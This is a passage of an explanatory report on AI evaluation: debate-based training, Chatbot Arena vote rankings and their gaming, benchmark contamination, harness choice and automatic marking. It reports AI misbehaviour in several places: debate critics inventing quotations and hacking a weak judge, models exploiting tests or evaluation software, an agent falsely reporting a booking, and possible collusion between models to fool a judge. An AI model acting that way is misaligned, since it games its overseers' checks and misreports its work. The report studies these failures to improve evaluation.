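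Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate even though the critic was hacking the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it sometimes agreed with the solver at first and then attacked in its final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

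These two results are compatible because an unreliable judge can still give useful rewards. Suppose a harsh critic reduces the judge's approval to 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. With 75 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, the judge's coefficient would be about 0.25, almost the same as for the overly lenient judge in the table. But being right would raise the solver's chance of approval by 25 percentage points with the harsh judge and only 11 with the lenient one. A low coefficient shows that the judge makes mistakes, but not how much reason the solver still has to be right.

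### Does the critic need training too?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies how to oversee AI systems, tested the solver and the critic separately, without training any models, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if, for example, the solver submitted the best of ten solutions while the critic submitted either a random critique or the best of ten.

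Selecting solutions to programming problems by the judge's score alone won more verdicts but produced fewer correct programs. The same method raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, so selecting by a weak judge's score does not always reduce accuracy. Adding a critic reduced the solver's wins and increased its accuracy on programming problems and on mathematical proofs written for a proof-checking program. But choosing the most effective critiques instead of random ones made no detectable difference.

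Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. To check whether debate helped only by adding more text, Arcadia Alignment allowed a solver without a critic to think for longer. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, while extra thinking did better on proofs.

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver, which would mean developers can't avoid the difficulties of training two players against each other.

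The amount of optimisation pressure could explain the disagreement. Choosing the best of ten solutions produces a divergence of only 1.4 from the original model, compared with about 10 in Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-N test. At low pressure, an ordinary critique may be enough to expose the few tricks the solver happens to use. Over a long training run, an unchanging critic becomes a fixed part of the scoring system, and the solver can learn what it misses. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that optimising the critic may help only after the solver has begun to exploit the unoptimised one.

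The null result is also uncertain. The main analysis used only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as the researchers optimised the critic harder, so they could have missed a small benefit. To save money, they gave the critics no private reasoning. A critic often announced several flaws, withdrew each one, and then found a real error, by which time the judge had good reason to distrust it. Best-of-N treats each question separately, so a trick found on one question can't be reused on the next.

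Developers can also keep training the judge alongside the model it scores. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) reports that new features in the model's writing fooled such a judge briefly, then stopped working as the judge adjusted, even though the model kept using them. The judge also trained on old outputs so that it would still detect earlier tricks. Gao and colleagues had predicted a similar benefit from retraining reward models on fresh human ratings. But the adaptive judge was about seven times the size of the model it scored and learned from examples of good work. Debate is meant for cases where the judge is weaker than the models it judges and such examples may not exist.

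### Judges, critics and model size

Even without any training, a critic helps some judges and not others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. The judges could see each task and the proposed solution, so the critic had no secret information. Adding a critic improved the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

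In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked solutions less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both of their conditions are plausible, though, since a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add, and a judge that accepts everything the critic says has only shifted its trust to the critic.

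In the pairs where debate succeeded, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. This helps training more than stopping them from rejecting correct ones, because rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward, while approving a wrong one teaches the model to produce more like it.

Kenton and colleagues got a related result by weakening their judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so it could rarely solve a problem unaided. The judge stayed reliable longest when the solver could answer the critic. It became unreliable sooner with a critic but no rebuttal, and soonest with no critic. With rebuttals, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttals. The stronger judge gained nothing from rebuttals because it already judged well without them.

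In the debates with the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with accusations and capital letters. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it was given both sides' arguments. Debate may therefore help a judge that can't find the answer alone, as long as it can still check a specific claim about the answer.

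Task difficulty matters because debate can't add much if the players and the judge already do well. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model in the Wells experiment could already solve most of its problems and judge the solutions. They think Wells and colleagues therefore limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments, so that it had something left to learn. With so few real errors to find, a critic may have to invent some to win. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, so their critic could often win by finding a real mistake. They also trained a more capable model and limited the length of its critiques, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

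If a model is too weak for its role, training may achieve nothing. Guan and Hou tried prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model's main run, the prover hardly changed during training, and its reward mostly stayed below zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave every claim a probability close to 50%, and the prover's sub-claims were barely related to the claims above them.

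The prover barely changed, so it can't have learned to exploit much, although Guan and Hou describe their agents as exploiting weaknesses in the estimator. The experiment is better evidence that small models struggle with the protocol than that the protocol rewards dishonesty. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is not only a matter of scale, because incentives that work in theory may not give a model anything it can learn from step by step. They may be right, but they did not test a large model. Arnesen and colleagues succeeded with an 8-billion-parameter model, but it only had to select quotations and argue from them, which is easier than breaking a claim into logically connected parts.

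### Tasks without an answer key

All of these experiments used tasks with known answers so researchers could measure accuracy. Developers need debate most for tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research, summaries of very long documents and decisions that involve conflicting values. A critic can show that a calculation is wrong by pointing to one line, but showing that a research plan is poor is harder, and a judge may be less able to tell a valid objection from a merely persuasive one. Kenton and colleagues regard applying debate to such tasks as the most important open question.

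Even where Kenton and colleagues did not use the correct answers as rewards, they needed them to discover that accuracy had collapsed without word limits and that critiques of up to 150 words were safe. Without such answers, a developer working on research plans could notice that the critic was winning every debate, but would find it harder to see whether a particular limit was helping the solver improve. The developer also could not calculate the Matthews coefficient, which requires knowing which answers are right.

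Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth. Gao and colleagues' large reward model served the same purpose in their experiment. The stronger judge could reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge used in training. If both judges shared a weakness, such as a preference for confident writing, the stronger judge's score would rise along with the reward, and the developer would see no problem.

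The maths experiments also based the reward only on the final answer, so a solver could reason badly, reach the right number and still earn a full reward. This makes debate less useful, because a critic who finds a flaw in the reasoning hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. For many real tasks, such as explaining why a medicine is safe, the reasoning is much of what people want.

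Another untested assumption is that both players will keep trying to win. Models with aims of their own could cooperate to fool the judge, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate would not give accurate rewards in that case. They propose starting debate training while models are still well-behaved enough not to collude. Kenton and colleagues told a model to give wrong answers, but this is only a mild test of the assumption, because the model had no lasting aim to protect and could get more reward by ignoring the instruction.

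## Chatbot rankings decided by users' votes

Most of what people ask chatbots has no single correct answer. Two good cover letters for the same job, or two good explanations of inflation, can be quite different. So Chatbot Arena, a website that began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, lets the person who asked the question pick the better answer. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

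On Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site combines the votes into a public ranking. It had collected over 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the method in *Chatbot Arena*. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by April 2025 people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the site's scores.

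### From votes to ratings

Arena can't simply count wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks sports teams and players of online games. The method gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ. The probability that a user prefers model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Arena calculates the chatbot strengths that best fit all the votes. It converts them to ratings on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten times the strength.

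In the week ending 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site. A 24-point lead means Gemini's strength is 10^(24/400), or about 1.15, times Claude's, so leaving ties aside, it should win 1.15/2.15 of their contests, or about 53%. Even against Kimi K3, which was 22nd with 1488 points, it should win only 56%. A habit that wins a few extra votes in every hundred can therefore move a model up many places.

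### What a vote measures

The goal is a better model, and the proxy is a user's quick preference between two answers. That preference is most reliable when the user can judge an answer by reading it, as with a joke or a birthday message, but it can mislead when the answer contains a medical or historical claim that the user doesn't check. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

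*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that chatbot rankings based on users' votes measure how persuasive a model is to typical users with typical questions, not how well it handles long tasks with real consequences. This describes the limits fairly, though pleasing the person who asked is also part of being useful.

The models compete without seeing each other's answers, so neither can point out the other's mistakes. If the two answers contradict each other, the user can tell that at least one is wrong, but still has to work out which.

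The questions also come from a particular group of users. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that many are software developers. One released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited questions to 12,000 characters, so users could not ask a chatbot to work on a long document.

### Length, formatting and tone

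By 2024, some small models ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many of their users expected. LMSYS, the research group then running the arena, tested whether the answers' style could explain this in *Does style matter?* (2024). It measured each answer's length and counted its headings, lists and pieces of bold text.

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, only the difference in strength between two models affects the odds of winning. LMSYS added a term for each difference in style. For length, the difference is

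(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which LMSYS then normalised. An extra 20 word fragments count for a lot if the other answer has only 20, but for very little if it has 500. The computer estimates the strengths of the models and the effects of style together, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths. It therefore estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

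Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If one unit of the normalised measure is a standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answer is one unit longer should win about 56% of votes against an equally strong rival. That equals a lead of about 43 rating points, slightly more than the gap between first and 22nd place in November 2026.

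These are some of the changes in rank from August 2024:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The correction for style may be too strong for some models. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and LMSYS acknowledges that its data can't separate this benefit from a preference for length itself. In August 2025, Arena went back to uncorrected ratings for its ranking of models that search the web, because style seemed to affect votes differently there.

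Correcting for length also leaves companies free to look for other features that please voters. In a later analysis, Arena had a language model label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers (enthusiastic and highly encouraging) beat neutral answers 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate equals a lead of 100 points. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Their loss to very negative answers was narrow, and perhaps happened because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

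When Arena also corrected for tone and emojis, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. A company that trained a model on users' votes would probably teach it to be warm and encouraging, whether or not the user's idea deserved it. However, enthusiasm isn't quite the same as flattery, and better models may happen to be more cheerful.

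By October 2026, the correction for style was the default view of the main text ranking, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

### Publishing the best of many versions

A company can also gain points without changing how its models write. Suppose it privately tests several versions of a model, all with a true rating of 1500, and publishes only the highest scorer. Because the number of votes is limited, each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, so it will usually be within 20 points of 1500.

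With two versions, the higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. If the errors follow a bell curve, the gap averages 2 × 10/√π, or 11.3 points. The company can therefore expect to publish a rating of about 1505.6. The expected gain for larger numbers of versions comes from the same calculation extended to the maximum of N random draws:

| Versions tested | Expected gain, standard error 10 | Expected gain, standard error 5 |
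|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

The first ten versions provide most of the benefit. The number of votes matters more, because quadrupling it halves both the standard error and the gain. In September 2026, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ± 5 points after 27,189 votes. By the same scaling, a new model with 3,000 votes would have a margin of about 15 points and a standard error of nearly 8, which lies between the two columns.

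This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which choosing the version with the highest score also favors versions whose scores were raised by chance errors. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Suppose the true ratings and the errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 versions will then score about 28 points above the average version, and half of that lead will remain when new users vote.

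### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and the reply

Singh and colleagues found that large companies were doing this. They studied two million votes on 243 models from 42 companies and research groups, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena and had noticed that users were seeing one of them less often than its rivals.

In a sample of contests from early 2025, "The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private model versions from Meta and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Meta tested its 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Arena did not require companies to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

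The researchers also tried private testing themselves. They entered the same small model twice without telling the operators, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two ratings for the same model were within the margin of error. This is correct, because each rating had a margin of about 20 points. But a company that can choose which rating to publish benefits from that kind of error, so the reply doesn't answer the objection.

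The operators had a stronger case about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues describe their simulated benefit as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. On a bell curve, those figures would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, also criticizes the simulation because the assumed spread determines the answer. In the operators' own simulation, which used real arena data, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each added about 11 points. This matches the last row of the table for a standard error of 5.

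The operators added that the advantage fades as new users vote. If the published rating gives all votes equal weight, an 11-point bonus from 3,000 votes falls to about one point after 27,000 more. By then the company has already had the publicity from its launch.

They also argued that a benchmark is meant to help a company find its best model. This is right if "best" means most useful. But if one of the 27 versions wins because it is the most flattering, new voters will like the flattery as much as the earlier ones did, and its rating will stay high. Collecting more votes removes luck from the ranking, but it doesn't make voters any more likely to prefer the most useful model.

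On fairness, the operators said any company could test as many versions of its models as the site had room for, and that they had published this policy in March 2024. They said they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than for either OpenAI or xAI. The policy still favours companies that can afford to produce many versions.

### Training on the arena's questions

Private testing also gives a company a supply of users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. The ranking's operators objected that open models accounted for 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately. Including the 8.9% that went to those models brings the total for open models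 to 38.6%.

To see what this data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. The versions differed only in how much of their training material came from the arena:

| Share of arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from arena users, but did not improve its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to the arena without getting better in general.

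The operators pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the trained versions. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with the arena's. But that correlation was measured on existing models and might be weaker for a model trained specifically on arena data. The MMLU result is also ambiguous, because training on the public's questions may make a model more helpful without improving its knowledge of academic subjects such as chemistry.

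Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 chatbots to users, although it listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley-Terry model can compare two chatbots that were never paired if they faced the same opponents, but only if users keep asking similar kinds of question. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of questions in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50%. A chatbot that was removed early keeps a rating based mostly on questions in English, and its old results still affect the ratings of the chatbots it faced.

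### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and one of its models, Maverick, took second place in the arena. The ranked version differed from the one people could download. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had "optimized" the ranked version "for conversationality".

The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so people could see what voters had preferred. In a statement that Willison reproduced on 8 April, they said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the public version to the arena and promised to tighten their rules.

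The ranked model's votes may well have reflected users' real preferences, but its rating gave no information about the model Meta was offering to the public. More votes or more careful voters would not have solved this problem.

### The rules in late 2026

Arena's rules now cover this case. According to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which gives Arena's rules as of October 2026, a company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model if the released version differs from the one tested. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

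The rules on private testing have changed less. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including for abandoned versions, and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena still lets companies test several versions and withdraw them, and still gives them the results privately, along with users' conversations.

Arena has added a warning label to some models' scores. Under an earlier set of rules, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a score was "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Under the version dated 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any model that had been through anonymous testing is labelled "preliminary" until it receives "enough" new votes. The newer rule covers more models but no longer specifies how many votes are needed.

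Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records many smaller fixes. In July 2025, the site began discarding most copies of very common questions, which removes about 10% of votes. It also began discarding conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its name. In May 2026, it began correcting for two biases it had found when it turned some ordinary chats into contests. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Researchers have shown that people can manipulate such rankings with targeted votes, and Arena now removes votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

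Arena has also started to measure things other than preference. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models partly on how they behave during longer tasks. One of its scores originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and a model that made none earned no credit. This made the score misleading even if no company tried to exploit it. In September, Arena changed the formula to count every turn it could judge.

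Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major AI laboratory uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. If much of that money comes from companies in the ranking, Arena has a reason to avoid rules that would drive them away. That would be a conflict of interest, but not evidence that Arena has favoured anyone.

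### The case for voting

The strongest reason to use votes is that users keep asking new questions. A company can memorise the answers to a fixed benchmark if they leak, but the arena has no answer key. Although the company can study old questions, the next user will ask something else and judge the answer themselves.

Some questions do recur, however. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. Knowing one month's questions therefore helps somewhat with the next month's.

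Users also vote on answers to requests that no examiner would think of or know how to mark. The mix of requests changes as people find new uses for chatbots, so the arena can stay relevant without anyone writing a new test. Singh and colleagues accept much of this. Their five main recommendations would all keep the voting but change how Arena tests, samples and removes models.

Competition helped to protect the ranking, though not inside the contests themselves. Cohere's researchers had a reason to investigate because Arena seemed to be showing their model too rarely, and they had the data and skill to do it. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their claims, as Arena's operators did. Together, the two sides estimated the effect of private testing much better than the public or most other entrants could have.

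People who use these rankings don't necessarily believe them. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, mostly doctoral students, for *The Trust Paradox*. They report that all eight distrusted AI rankings but still used them as rough guides. One described a ranking as a "prior" that narrowed the search for a model. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and seven tested models for themselves.

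The finding that all eight participants use rankings is doubtful, because five had known little or nothing about such rankings before the study and only three described using one to filter their options. The finding that all eight preferred rankings based on votes to those based on fixed tests is better supported. They found votes easier to interpret, and several did not know what a given MMLU score meant. One also trusted votes more because the questions came from real users.

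Using the arena to draw up a shortlist makes sense. A model 100 points behind the leader would lose 64% of its contests against the leader, so a user has some reason to leave it out. But in November 2026 the models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another. They included Claude Fable 5.2, which had just entered the ranking, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena had first listed in February. Someone choosing between those two for a long programming job would learn almost nothing from their ratings.

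## Benchmarks with fixed tasks

Chatbot Arena has no answer key, so its users' opinions determine its ranking. Most other benchmarks give every model the same tasks and mark the results automatically, so flattery and attractive formatting are less likely to win points. The goal is to learn how well a model would do useful work, and the proxy is the share of tasks it passes. But when the tasks stay the same, developers can find out what they are.

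A typical example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a description and the code from before the problem was fixed. It passes if its fix satisfies a set of tests that it can't see. OpenAI tells the benchmark's history in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

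### How a benchmark becomes a race

Benchmark scores affect a company's market position, its funding and the attention it gets from regulators, as Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Evaluation*. Few customers can try a dozen models on a month of their own work, so many compare published scores, which is why companies advertise them. The first paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's scores on three benchmarks as 98%, 99.9% and 100%.

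OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers competed for small leads on SWE-bench Verified, according to the technology news site The Decoder. But a score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points may only reflect which 500 problems are in the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that in 29 of them the best models' scores were so close together that the benchmark could no longer separate them well.

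### Leaked questions and answers

Language models are trained on large collections of web pages, which can include benchmark questions and often their answers. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen without intent to cheat, since a developer who collects public code to train a programming model will also collect the repairs that models are supposed to produce on SWE-bench.

Researchers can look for leaks by searching training data for the questions. In one large collection of web text, *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 16.2% of those in its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Training on that collection would expose a model to those questions, but the model might not memorize them.

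Another way is to hide one of the wrong answer options and ask the model to supply it. Nobody could deduce its exact wording from the question, so a model that gets it right has probably seen the question before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used both methods on 513 MMLU questions. A search for matching text flagged 13.8% of them, while the guessing test flagged 72.5% on average across six models. The second figure is so high partly because it includes partial reconstructions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, partly reconstructed 76.6% of the options but got none exactly right. Estimates of how many questions have leaked therefore depend heavily on what researchers count as evidence. The estimated effect on scores is 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the subject area.

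OpenAI tested for leaks in SWE-bench Verified by giving GPT-5 each problem and its official solution. GPT-5 then questioned another model for up to 15 turns to draw out details that GPT-5 had not revealed. All three models questioned, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the official solution or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's model did this when given only a problem's ID.

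This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how often they relied on them. Models can also guess much about a familiar project. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models could recall file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench problems, but also up to 53% for files from outside the benchmark.

Leaks matter most when the test is unfair. In one problem, the hidden tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. A programmer new to the project would probably fail, but GPT-5.2 had learned the name from the project's release notes. OpenAI had software engineers review 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. A programmer who solved all the benchmark's other problems would score about 84%. The best published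 score was already 80.9%, so much of any further improvement would have had to come from knowing what the flawed tests required.

Researchers have also leaked questions on purpose to measure the effect. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that adding a single copy of a test to the training data lowered a model's prediction error on it below the lowest level expected without the leak. The models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.1 on 50 MMLU-Pro questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 50% to 82%. Because the model was deliberately trained on those exact questions, accidental leaks probably raise scores much less.

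### Training for the kind of task on the test

A developer who never sees the test questions may still know what kind of task the test uses, such as repairing Python code or answering multiple-choice questions in English. Truong and colleagues argue that this knowledge is enough to distort training. Better protection against leaks would not help, because the developer is preparing for the kind of task and not for particular questions.

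A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose the public values mathematics and legal advice equally, and a developer has limited resources to divide between them. The limit is that the squares of its AI model's two skill levels must add up to 1. If the published test covers only mathematics, the highest-scoring AI model has a skill of 1 in mathematics and 0 in law, which averages 0.5. A balanced AI model would have about 0.71 in each. It would be 41% more useful to the public, but would score 0.71 on the test instead of 1.

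The specialised model is better at mathematics, and new mathematics questions would give the same result, so this isn't cheating. The Goodhart effect appears only when people take the score as a measure of general ability. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published selection of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for the public if it omits some of the tasks that matter. No evaluator knows all of those tasks, so none can publish a complete set.

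Outsiders can't easily measure this kind of specialisation in commercial models because companies rarely disclose what they trained on. The Chatbot Arena experiment gives some evidence, since training on the site's questions more than doubled a model's win rate on a test of similar questions without improving its MMLU score. Another clue comes from the public contest on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The organiser, the ARC Prize Foundation, keeps the puzzles it uses to rank contestants secret. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Contestants couldn't study the secret puzzles, so they had made great progress on puzzles of that type. But they knew the format and built their systems for it, so the score doesn't show whether those systems can do anything else.

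### Choosing the test setup

A benchmark score also depends on the software that connects the model to the test. This software, often called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. A developer that can choose among several harnesses can publish the highest score it gets.

The effect is unusually large on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games with no instructions, where players have to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. In ARC Prize's standard setup, models from all companies use the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second setup uses features that the model's developer designed for it. For OpenAI's models, these features keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories instead of cutting them off.

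In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The gap was even larger for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% and 62.7% according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra reached 96.7% with the adapted setup even at the lowest reasoning setting, so the choice of setup affected its score far more than the reasoning setting did.

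The gap alone doesn't prove that OpenAI gamed the test. ARC Prize ran both versions itself on puzzles it keeps private, and published both results. The adapted setup was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run, so the higher score didn't come from spending more on computing. Customers can also use the same features. OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that agents do best when they remember what they have done. A person playing the same games wouldn't have to forget their reasoning after every move.

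The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as a way to compare companies fairly. Both setups are useful, the standard one for comparing models under identical conditions and the adapted one for showing what a customer could get from a particular company's product. But comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. Another post by Mowshowitz gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%. A reader who compares that with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on the adapted setup will conclude that OpenAI's model is better at these games, but Anthropic's model leads by almost nine points when both use the standard setup.

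ARC Prize now labels and publishes both kinds of result. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a simpler policy of running every model on the same setup. This stops companies from picking a favourable setup, but a shared setup that suits some models better than others will still affect the ranking.

### Passing without doing the task

Automatic marking also allows a form of judge hacking in which an agent satisfies the program that marks its work without completing the work. A coding agent, for instance, might write code that passes the visible tests but wouldn't work for a real user. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which leading models exploited test cases or the evaluation software. They stress that these examples come from particular tasks and don't show how common the behaviour is.

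There is better evidence on how often the opportunity arises. SWE-bench Pro is a larger and harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 tasks in its public set. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit in which software engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. AI agents doing a similar review judged that 4.1% did. A model that passes a weak test with an incomplete fix may have made a mistake. But if developers train a model on tasks with similar weaknesses, the training will reward incomplete fixes as much as complete ones.

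The risk is similar when a language model does the marking. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a small model judge customer-service agents from records of their actions. It passed 17.3% of the runs that had failed. For example, an agent might say it had made a booking when the booking system had returned an error. Using criteria derived from runs with known outcomes lowered the figure to 11.5%, a difference of only three runs.

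Errors like these can change who wins. Suppose agent A completes 60% of its tasks and agent B completes 55%, and the judge passes every real success. If the judge also passes 5% of A's failures, A scores 62%. If B writes more convincing reports and the judge passes 25% of B's failures, B scores just over 66% and ranks above A.

### What happens when researchers re-test models

Researchers can estimate how much of a score comes from familiarity by changing the questions without changing what they require. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near each bug so that it looked different but behaved the same. For example, "QuerySet", a name that appears throughout one well-known project, could become "LedgerSuite".

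| Model | Original version | Disguised version | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The models kept between three-quarters and nine-tenths of their original scores. Gemini's drop is the largest partly because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. Changing only the names lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, more than any other single kind of change. Rewording only the descriptions lowered them by at most 2 points.

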